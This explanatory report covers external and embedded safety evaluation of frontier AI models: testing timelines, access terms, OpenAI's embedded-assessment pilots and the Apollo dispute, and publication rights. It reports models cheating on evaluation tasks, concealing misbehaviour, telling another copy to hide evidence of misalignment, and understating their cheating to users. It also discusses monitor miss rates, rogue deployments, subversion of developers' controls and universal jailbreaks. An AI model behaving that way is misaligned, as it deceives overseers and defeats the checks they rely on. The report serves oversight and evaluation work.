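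A right to query the raw records matters because a summary can leave out what the developer failed to count. Suppose a developer reports that its software flagged 1,000 of a million conversations as dangerous and that staff confirmed 800 of them. The evaluator reads a random 3,000 of the unflagged conversations and finds six dangerous ones. That suggests the software missed about 2,000, though the sample is so small that the number could plausibly be anywhere from 700 to 4,300. To protect privacy, the evaluator could run such queries on the developer's computers after the developer removes names and other identifying details. For internal tests, the raw records are the full transcripts, including those from discarded runs.

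The developer should promise to report any error, within a fixed time, to everyone who received the data. For example, it might discover that its grading software had counted answers cut off by a length limit as refusals, which would make a model look safer than it was. It should then send corrected data and keep the old version, so that evaluators can measure the difference, as Allen and colleagues did. Meta publishes a list of changes and corrections to its *Widely Viewed Content Report*, and an AI developer could do the same for the figures it gives evaluators.

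The evaluator should keep a list of what the developer refused to provide and why, and secure the right to publish it. Because developers may answer only the exact question asked, the evaluator should also ask what other relevant records exist. The developer can issue an attestation, a formal statement that others can cite, confirming that its answer is complete. If the developer ran seven internal tests for deception and shared the results of four, readers would then know that the other three exist.

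## Testing a model before release

Before a model is released, nobody outside the company can open an ordinary account to check usage logs they doubt, as an evaluator can with a public chatbot. The developer supplies the model for testing, sets the deadline, answers the evaluator's questions and usually reads the report before the public does.

### From the agreement to the system card

In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for writing software. METR published a dated log of the work, in which readers can see at what stage information went missing.

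Outside testing starts with a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators. Under these agreements, an evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval to publish and must keep its own work, the outputs of any unreleased model and the agreement's terms confidential. "Unreleased" covers individual snapshots of a model, so a finding about an early checkpoint can stay confidential after the final model is released. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators regardless of what they find. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models.

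The developer gives the evaluator a checkpoint to test. OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and on 11 November it told METR that the second was final. A day later, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November, only two days after the warning. The whole evaluation took two weeks.

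The evaluator also needs time for elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do and often involves building or adapting a harness. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half its attempts. With METR's own harness, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex, METR's preliminary estimate was under an hour. OpenAI's later advice to run at least a baseline through Codex is sensible, but an evaluator who used only Codex would have badly underestimated this model.

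Only the developer can answer some questions, so METR sent OpenAI a checklist. OpenAI replied that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It also assumed that time horizons would stay below 20 hours for the next six months. In its public table, METR supports this assumption only by saying that OpenAI "shared confidential information", so readers know the conclusion depends on this information but can't judge it.

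METR had introduced the checklist a few months earlier for GPT-5. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) said the answers had made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Written answers are better than none because a developer that gives a false one can later be caught, but they are still evidence from the developer rather than from the evaluator.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR says both sides informally understood that this review was about confidentiality, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

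Most people who hear about a test will read only the few lines about it in the system card. For GPT-5, OpenAI checked its test summaries with the evaluators but made the final decisions about the card's content, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

### How much time and access evaluators had

The blogger miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect published testing times for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, then spot-checked them. The table combines these times with details from METR, OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Dashes mark details missing from these sources.

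| Evaluator and model | Time | Version | Safeguards | Raw chain of thought | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | — | — | METR's report, OpenAI's summary |
| METR, o3 (April 2025) | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Earlier checkpoints | — | Apparently not | METR's report, OpenAI's summary |
| METR, GPT-5 (August 2025) | Three weeks | Early checkpoints, launch candidates | — | Yes | METR's report, after OpenAI's review |
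| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Two weeks | Two checkpoints, the second final | — | Yes | METR's report, after OpenAI's review |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | — | Final checkpoint | Normal and "railfree" versions | Yes | METR's report, after OpenAI's review; OpenAI's summary |
| Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints | — | — | No formal assessment |
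| AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Under a week | Early snapshot | — | — | Anthropic's summary |
| AISI, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 8 days | — | — | — | Anthropic's system card |
| AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 working days | — | — | — | Anthropic's system card |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Several rounds | Early access | On, with live feedback from the filters | Yes | OpenAI's summary |
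| CAISI, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | One week each | — | — | — | Anthropic's system cards |

The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI was counting business days. The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of this kind, and none of the tests with a known length lasted that long. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Many companies never say how long their testers had, so the table can't show how long testers typically get.

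The two government institutes test unreleased models by agreement with the developers, so, like METR, they depend on the developers' goodwill. These agreements can be broad. For o3, OpenAI gave the American institute early access to test cyber and biological abilities. The British institute could also test chemical and autonomous abilities and an early version of the safeguards. But three working days is very little time to test a new model, even for a well-staffed institute.

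The Future of Life Institute reports that at least one external evaluator of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had between three and five weeks, longer than most of the tests in the table, and that evaluators could query a preview version with its safety filters off. Google said its testers included civil society and commercial organisations but left them unnamed, as it often does. Google's own staff rated how harmful the outputs were and wrote the reports, and without the testers' names, nobody outside the company could ask them whether it had described the results fairly.

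### Why METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in the summer of 2026. METR received the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up Codex and new answers to its questions about risk (METR, 2026). It also received a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes using a railfree variant to test how the model responded to biology questions with both peaceful and dangerous uses.

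METR still could not say how capable the model was, because the model cheated too often. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn what was in a hidden test set. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

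| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. A simplified example shows how the three estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30% and a time horizon under 20 hours, while counting it as success gives a rate of 80% and a time horizon over 20 hours. Leaving out the cheating gives three successes in five tasks, and five tasks are too few to support either conclusion.

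Scoring an attempt that involved cheating as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. The raw chain of thought can help an evaluator spot the cheating, but it may not show what the model would have done without the shortcut. To find that out, METR would need to close the loopholes, clarify the rules and rerun the tasks. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. It would also need longer tasks, because its current ones can't give reliable measurements anywhere near 270 hours.

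Counting cheating runs as successes raised the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold. It would have made much less difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An automated monitor flagged 27 of that model's 385 runs, and staff confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the estimate from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement did little to support it. If OpenAI cites the conclusion as outside confirmation, it will be relying partly on evidence it supplied itself.

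### How developers describe the results

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarizes METR's report in one paragraph and links to the original. The summary correctly reports that METR did not consider its time-horizon result robust and relied partly on information from OpenAI. But it omits the three estimates, so readers can't tell how large the uncertainty was.

OpenAI's summary is also milder about the model's behaviour. METR wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had some overt undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. The internal incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. In the summary, OpenAI mentions only the cheating, which it says may reflect better instruction following and training to be persistent, and leaves out METR's warning about formal oversight. OpenAI does include some evidence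 of concealment elsewhere in the card, where it reports AISI's finding that the model often played down its cheating when describing its work to users.

Even within the card, AISI's findings about safeguards are easy to miss. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work for many different requests. It found some for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find more. OpenAI reports this frankly, but on page 77. The card opens with the six "most important things to know", where OpenAI says that it tested its safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release and that it fixes jailbreaks as people report them. The list doesn't mention that AISI kept finding new ones.

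OpenAI also points out that AISI could see the safety monitor's reasoning and live feedback from the filters, which real attackers could not see. This reverses the limited-access objection, because the evaluator may have had too much access. That is a fair reason to doubt that an ordinary attacker would succeed within hours, but it does not show that such an attacker would fail. AISI could test whether one would fail by trying again through an ordinary account.

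A short test that finds nothing alarming is especially easy to oversell. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint and ran "quick experiments", using a harness optimised for another model, o1. The results seemed in line with the benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A company could truthfully shorten this to "METR tested the model before release, and its results agreed with ours." That summary omits the seven-day limit, the earlier checkpoint and the harness optimised for o1, any of which could have led METR to underestimate the model's capabilities. OpenAI did include the caution that outsiders who test a fully trained model can give only "limited safety assurances".

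In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had to correct exaggerated descriptions of its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It explained that the work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations and that nobody should say it had "audited" either model. METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release, and a second checkpoint two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Declining was more useful to readers than reporting no problems after a rushed test, because nobody could mistake it for evidence that the model was safe.

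### What a nearly finished model cannot show

Even a long test with full access to the final checkpoint would miss much of what happens inside the company, including how the developer trained the model. A developer might penalise a model whenever its chain of thought reveals an intention to cheat, and the model might then learn to cheat without writing the intention down. An evaluator who reads the final model's reasoning would see nothing wrong. METR depends on OpenAI's word that it did not train GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this way.

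Testing just before release can also come too late, as Apollo argued about the Hugging Face break-in. The Future of Life Institute reports that outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it broadly to its own staff. A test of the model alone can't show which systems the company's agents can reach, who checks their work or how often monitoring misses something.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found bad behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. It reasoned that OpenAI, having caught the model cheating and hiding evidence, would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* contrasts this with Apollo's finding that 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice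 tests less often, or it may notice them just as often without saying so.

METR's argument has some force, but the number of incidents a company catches does not show how many it misses. METR had tested its own monitor on examples where the answer was known, and the monitor caught 95% of the cases of cheating but only 79% of artificial examples in which a model reasoned about deliberately underperforming. Someone would have to run such a test inside OpenAI to get similar figures for its internal monitoring.

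METR acknowledges that it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional pre-deployment test cannot settle whether that has happened. METR now proposes that developers let it examine their internal incidents and whether training may have hidden signs of worse misalignment. It also wants to study whether a company's own AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Outsiders could do this work only with access to the developer's internal records and systems.

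### Terms to agree before testing starts

An evaluator has most influence before it agrees to a test, because the developer may want to mention the test in its system card. At a minimum, the two sides should agree on these terms in writing:

1. The developer identifies the exact version it is supplying and says whether it expects to release that version. If it later changes the model, it describes the changes and lets the evaluator repeat a few key tests.
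2. The testing period starts when the evaluator has a working checkpoint, and it starts again if the developer replaces the checkpoint or reports a serious bug. Twenty business days is a reasonable starting point for a substantially new model.
3. The evaluator can test with safeguards on and off and can read the raw chain of thought. It gets the same access to any older model it uses for comparison. AISI could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning but not that of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, so OpenAI advises caution about comparisons that depend on the reasoning.
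4. The developer does not store or analyse the evaluator's questions and the model's answers without permission. Otherwise it could train later models on them, and the same test would no longer be informative. During METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the versions with visible reasoning lacked this protection.
5. The developer answers written questions about training, elicitation and internal use by a fixed date. The evaluator can publish the answers and any refusals.
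6. The evaluator can report that a test was inconclusive, or that it had too little time to reach a conclusion. The developer cannot describe either outcome as a clean result.
7. The system card states the number of working days, the version and the access, and includes a short paragraph of caveats in the evaluator's own words. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that paragraph could have given METR's three estimates and explained why it trusted none of them.

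## Working inside the developer

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model it had let some staff use had failed in ways that no existing pre-deployment test had captured. The model was trained to keep working on a task for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access, wrote new tests and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions before it let a limited group use the model again. An outsider running tests like the original ones on a finished model would probably have missed the same failures.

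Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model might also tamper with the training of its successor long before release. Apollo and others therefore asked for embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work within the developer and use some of its internal systems and records.

### METR's review of four companies

METR had tried something close to this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was advancing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The public report is more than 300 pages long, according to METR's lawyers,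 Neal & Leroy (2026).

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR says the depth of its access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

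The companies still controlled much of the evidence. METR learned of some incidents because companies reported them privately, and it relied on their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look readable. METR describes only one person as working inside a company, a researcher who spent some weeks there testing the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. An Anthropic employee had set up that exercise separately.

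The companies could not block the public report, but they could redact their own information. They could also withdraw silently at any point before approving its release, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR admits that its need for good working relationships with companies affected the design of the pilot and some of the judgments METR made, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

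### What the companies promised in September

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

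The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, also links to posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The signatories credit all five men with calling for embedded evaluators. Apollo Research makes the stronger claim that AI companies had "committed" to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. The clearest promises came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

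"Employee-like" access also leaves open which employee is meant, and a new sales recruit may never see a training record. The more than 100 people who signed the letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, proposed that embedded evaluators should have the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. Evaluators should also be able to talk candidly with relevant employees one to one, they said. They allowed exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. An evaluator can check access against this standard by asking what the company's own risk team used for its last assessment.

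Companies made a different promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, a signatory, describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. If the accord requires only that, a company could comply by hiring an auditor to review a single safety document, without giving anyone employee-like access.

This difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its first embedded assessments as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the assessments and finds OpenAI's claim plausible. But he points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and he thinks the company appears to be retreating from it. He may be right about both the Accord and the pledge, since the Accord seems to ask for much less.

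### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the models' internal workings. OpenAI said the assessors would use "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed.

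The table combines OpenAI's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, with Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A dash means these sources don't give the term.

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models subvert their developers, and whether anyone could tell | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and alignment |
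| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks, from early December | — |
| Staff | Six | — | Number not given; OpenAI approves each person | Interpretability researchers |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Relevant checkpoints from that run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | Model internals |
| Records | Relevant training data, test results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | The model's recorded attempts in training and testing, monitoring records for that run | Selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | — |
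| Further requests | — | METR sets priorities within the agreed access | OpenAI decides | — |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. It can ask OpenAI for more access as it works, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It can also take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027.

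The weak point in Transluce's terms is that it can review only "select" internal tests. If OpenAI shows it the five best of 30 alignment tests, readers can learn little about the other 25 from a favourable verdict. Transluce could reduce this problem by asking for a list of all the tests, even if it gives only their titles, and choosing some at random.

METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and METR doesn't claim that it covers more. It found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so readers know roughly what it examined. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

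Goodfire has a different role, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but outsiders have less reason to treat it as an independent check.

### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published six weeks before the pilot, it narrowed this to whether models ever try to subvert the methods their developers use to align and control them, or to align and control their successors. It argued that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence before it can safely continue. OpenAI adopted a version of them as the scope of Apollo's pilot:

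1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Both statements appear in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

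Chen did not say what access OpenAI had intended. Meinke wrote about the full scope and Chen about the initial access, so they may also have been describing different things. Apollo planned to assess the four claims in two stages and publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. If each stage corresponds to one report, OpenAI may see access to one part of one model's training as a starting point for the first stage.

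That reading still fits poorly with OpenAI's announcement, which promised models and checkpoints, in the plural, for the first stage alone, along with monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems had flagged. The words "selected" and "relevant" gave OpenAI some discretion, but hardly enough to reduce that list to one part of one model's training. If Meinke's account is accurate, OpenAI offered Apollo less than it had publicly promised.

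Apollo Research has an interest in getting wider access, and it knew when it signed that its access would be limited. It described "scoped rules of access" in its announcement. Before the dispute, it had also said that the terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo complains that OpenAI then narrowed an arrangement that was already a compromise.

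Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, took Apollo's side. In a memo that Faisal quotes, it wrote that the access was less than OpenAI had announced, which was already less than Altman had promised. It judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had acted on safety and not just talked about it, but she did not address the complaint about access.

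OpenAI could settle most of the factual dispute by publishing the scope it offered, with the names of unreleased models removed. The two sides were still in talks on 5 December. The outcome may affect more than one pilot, because OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting groups like Apollo.

### Which claims the narrower scope could test

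Each of the four claims needs different evidence, so the narrower scope would damage some more than others.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What one part of one model's training could show |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Tasks, grading rules and the model's attempts from every stage of training, and a record of changes | A bad incentive in that part, which would disprove the claim, but not the absence of one elsewhere |
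| Strong evaluations do not elicit subversion | Permission to run new tests on the models in use and read their raw reasoning, and the developer's full test results | At most, how checkpoints from that part behave, if Apollo can query them |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Logs from every system where staff use the models, monitoring alerts and incident reports | Nothing directly |
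| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Raw reasoning, the full training history, and tests of the monitors on known examples | Whether that part gave the model a reason to hide its reasoning |

The narrower scope suits the claim about training incentives best, but even there it could offer little reassurance. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something in a model's training rewards subversion, and that the problem, if it exists, is equally likely to be in any of ten parts. If an evaluator examines one part at random with a test that never misses a problem and finds nothing, the chance of a problem falls only from 30% to 28%. A clean result from examining all ten parts with a cruder test that catches 80% of problems would lower it to 8%. If the developer chooses the single part, a clean result could be even weaker evidence.

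A bad result would be much more informative than a good one. If Apollo found that one part of training rewarded a model for disabling its monitors, the claim that training did not incentivise subversion would be false. OpenAI might fairly reply that later training had removed the effect, but it would then have to show Apollo that training.

Apollo could partly test the claim about evaluations without a pilot, because anyone can query OpenAI's released models. But an ordinary account doesn't give access to unreleased models or to the raw reasoning that might show whether a model had identified a prompt as a possible test.

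Training records can't show whether models attempted subversion during internal use. An evaluator needs the usage logs, and how it can search them matters almost as much as having them. Suppose OpenAI's staff ran ten million agent sessions in a quarter. If an evaluator read 3,000 of these at random and found no attempts at subversion, then by the rule of three, up to 10,000 sessions could still have contained one. Now suppose the evaluator could run a monitor over all ten million sessions, and the monitor caught 80% of the attempts that the evaluator had planted. If the monitor found no real attempts, the evaluator could be fairly confident that there had been at most one, because the monitor would miss two attempts only 4% of the time. This assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, which may be false if a model is trying to hide them.

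Even that search could not establish Apollo's original claim that subversion was "never attempted". Evaluators and developers should make claims that evidence can support. For example, they could report that a monitor with a measured detection rate found no attempts in a search of all agent sessions between two dates.

The wording of the fourth claim changed, which affects the evidence needed to test it. In October, Apollo Research wrote that subversive reasoning "would be detected", but in November Apollo and OpenAI wrote "detectable". Reasoning is detectable if a person or program reading it could recognise the subversion, but it is detected only if a monitor is running, covers that use of the model and raises an alert that someone takes seriously. An evaluator could test the weaker November claim mainly with transcripts and training records. To test the October claim, it would need to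 see how OpenAI's monitoring works day to day.

If the scope stays as narrow as Meinke described, Apollo should mark the claim about internal use as not assessed in its reports, and limit any reassuring conclusion about the other three claims to the part of training it saw. OpenAI could not then fairly cite the pilot as evidence that its models do not subvert their developers.

### Anthropic, Google and the others

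Anthropic started giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026. Six METR staff work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks (Sizov, 2026, on the Ukrainian site InternetUA). This arrangement is close to the definition in the Forum's letter because it specifies which employees' access METR should match. Anthropic compares it to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, although a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose who examines it.

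Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The access therefore informed METR far more than it helped readers check METR's conclusions. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing the internal records had not settled the matter for METR or Anthropic's researchers.

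Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. In October, Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Google and Meta took part in METR's review in early 2026. They supplied models and information but, as far as METR's account shows, did not host evaluators. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists Musk's company xAI among those that have given METR access and free use of their models. These arrangements are useful but fall short of what Hassabis and Musk called for in September. Evidence that a company has gone further would include a named evaluator, a start date and published terms as specific as Transluce's.

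### How to write the scope

Apollo and OpenAI had agreed on four claims and on a list of the kinds of material Apollo would see, but their public announcements did not show which models or records Apollo needed for each claim. An evaluator can prevent much of this trouble by writing a separate entry for each claim, stating the evidence it requires, the access the developer has agreed to give, and what happens if the developer then refuses it. The table gives an invented entry for a claim about internal use.

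| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Between 1 January and 31 March, no AI agent that staff used inside the company tried to disable or evade its monitors. |
| Required evidence | A list of every system where staff ran agents, the full logs from each, all monitoring alerts and incident reports, and permission to plant test cases. |
| Agreed access | From 10 April to 22 May, four named evaluators can search all of these on company computers without asking permission for each search. The company first removes customers' data. |
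| If the company refuses access | It gives a written reason within five working days. If the two sides haven't resolved the matter after ten, the evaluator reports the claim as not assessed, and the company does not cite the assessment as support for it. |

The evaluator should list the evidence it needs before negotiating access. If it starts from what the developer is willing to share, it may end up with a claim that sounds much broader than the evidence behind it. The two sides can then compare the list with the access on offer and either widen the access or narrow the claim. For instance, if the developer will open the logs of only three of its five agent systems, both the claim and the report's headline should name those three.

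Words such as "selected", "relevant" and "initial" need care because they let the developer decide later what they cover. The scope can instead name the training runs or give the evaluator a complete list to choose from. If it must leave something open, it should specify who decides and by when. Any narrowing after the start date should count as a refusal of access, with the same consequences.

A developer may reasonably object that it can't predict everything an evaluator will need, and some of the best leads appear only after the work has begun. The agreement can set aside time for new requests and require a log of them, like the one Transluce plans to keep. If the developer refuses a new request, the original claim shouldn't automatically count as untestable, but the evaluator should be free to report that it had a lead it couldn't follow.

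If a developer agrees in the written scope which evidence would be enough to test a claim, it cannot easily say after the assessment finds a problem that the evaluator needed something else. If the developer refused to provide part of that evidence, the evaluator has a dated record of the refusal.

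## Securing the right to publish

A detailed scope settles what an evaluator can see, but readers may still see very little of it. Suppose an evaluator inside a company plants 100 attempts at sabotage, and the company's monitor misses 30. The draft report includes these numbers and describes the attempts. The company removes both as confidential, leaving only the claim that its monitoring has "significant gaps". The evidence is just as good, but the company can now reply that every monitor has gaps and that the report gives no examples.

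METR's November assessment of Anthropic has a similar weakness, because most of METR's best evidence is redacted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The benchmark scores METR could discuss publicly gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses of them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers have little else to help them narrow that range.

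### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

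The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working inside two AI companies at once. Both measures could weaken an evaluation, because staff may be less candid when a colleague is listening, and an evaluator limited to one company at a time depends more on that company's goodwill. Another person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the company regards as crucial intellectual property.

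Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over publication on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

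These replies are partly compatible with the public promises. An evaluator can control the wording of a report even if most of its evidence has been removed, and Amodei had promised freedom to publish "key findings", a freedom METR did have at Anthropic. It is harder to reconcile his promise with Anthropic approving new evaluators' reports. A new evaluator may well misunderstand something, but Anthropic could correct that by commenting on the draft. OpenAI's reply would improve on the contract excerpts it published in 2025, which required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing.

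OpenAI had set out its own terms on 22 September, in a document with four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for the work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions about its safeguards. It also wants every safety claim to state its assumptions, its limits, and the risks and conditions it covers, which would make it harder for a company to reinterpret a claim after an evaluator has disproved it. In return, developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions, though the word "request" leaves open who decides if the evaluator refuses.

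### Advance review

Most agreements let the developer read a draft. This protects both sides from factual errors and can stop an evaluator from accidentally publishing instructions for an attack.

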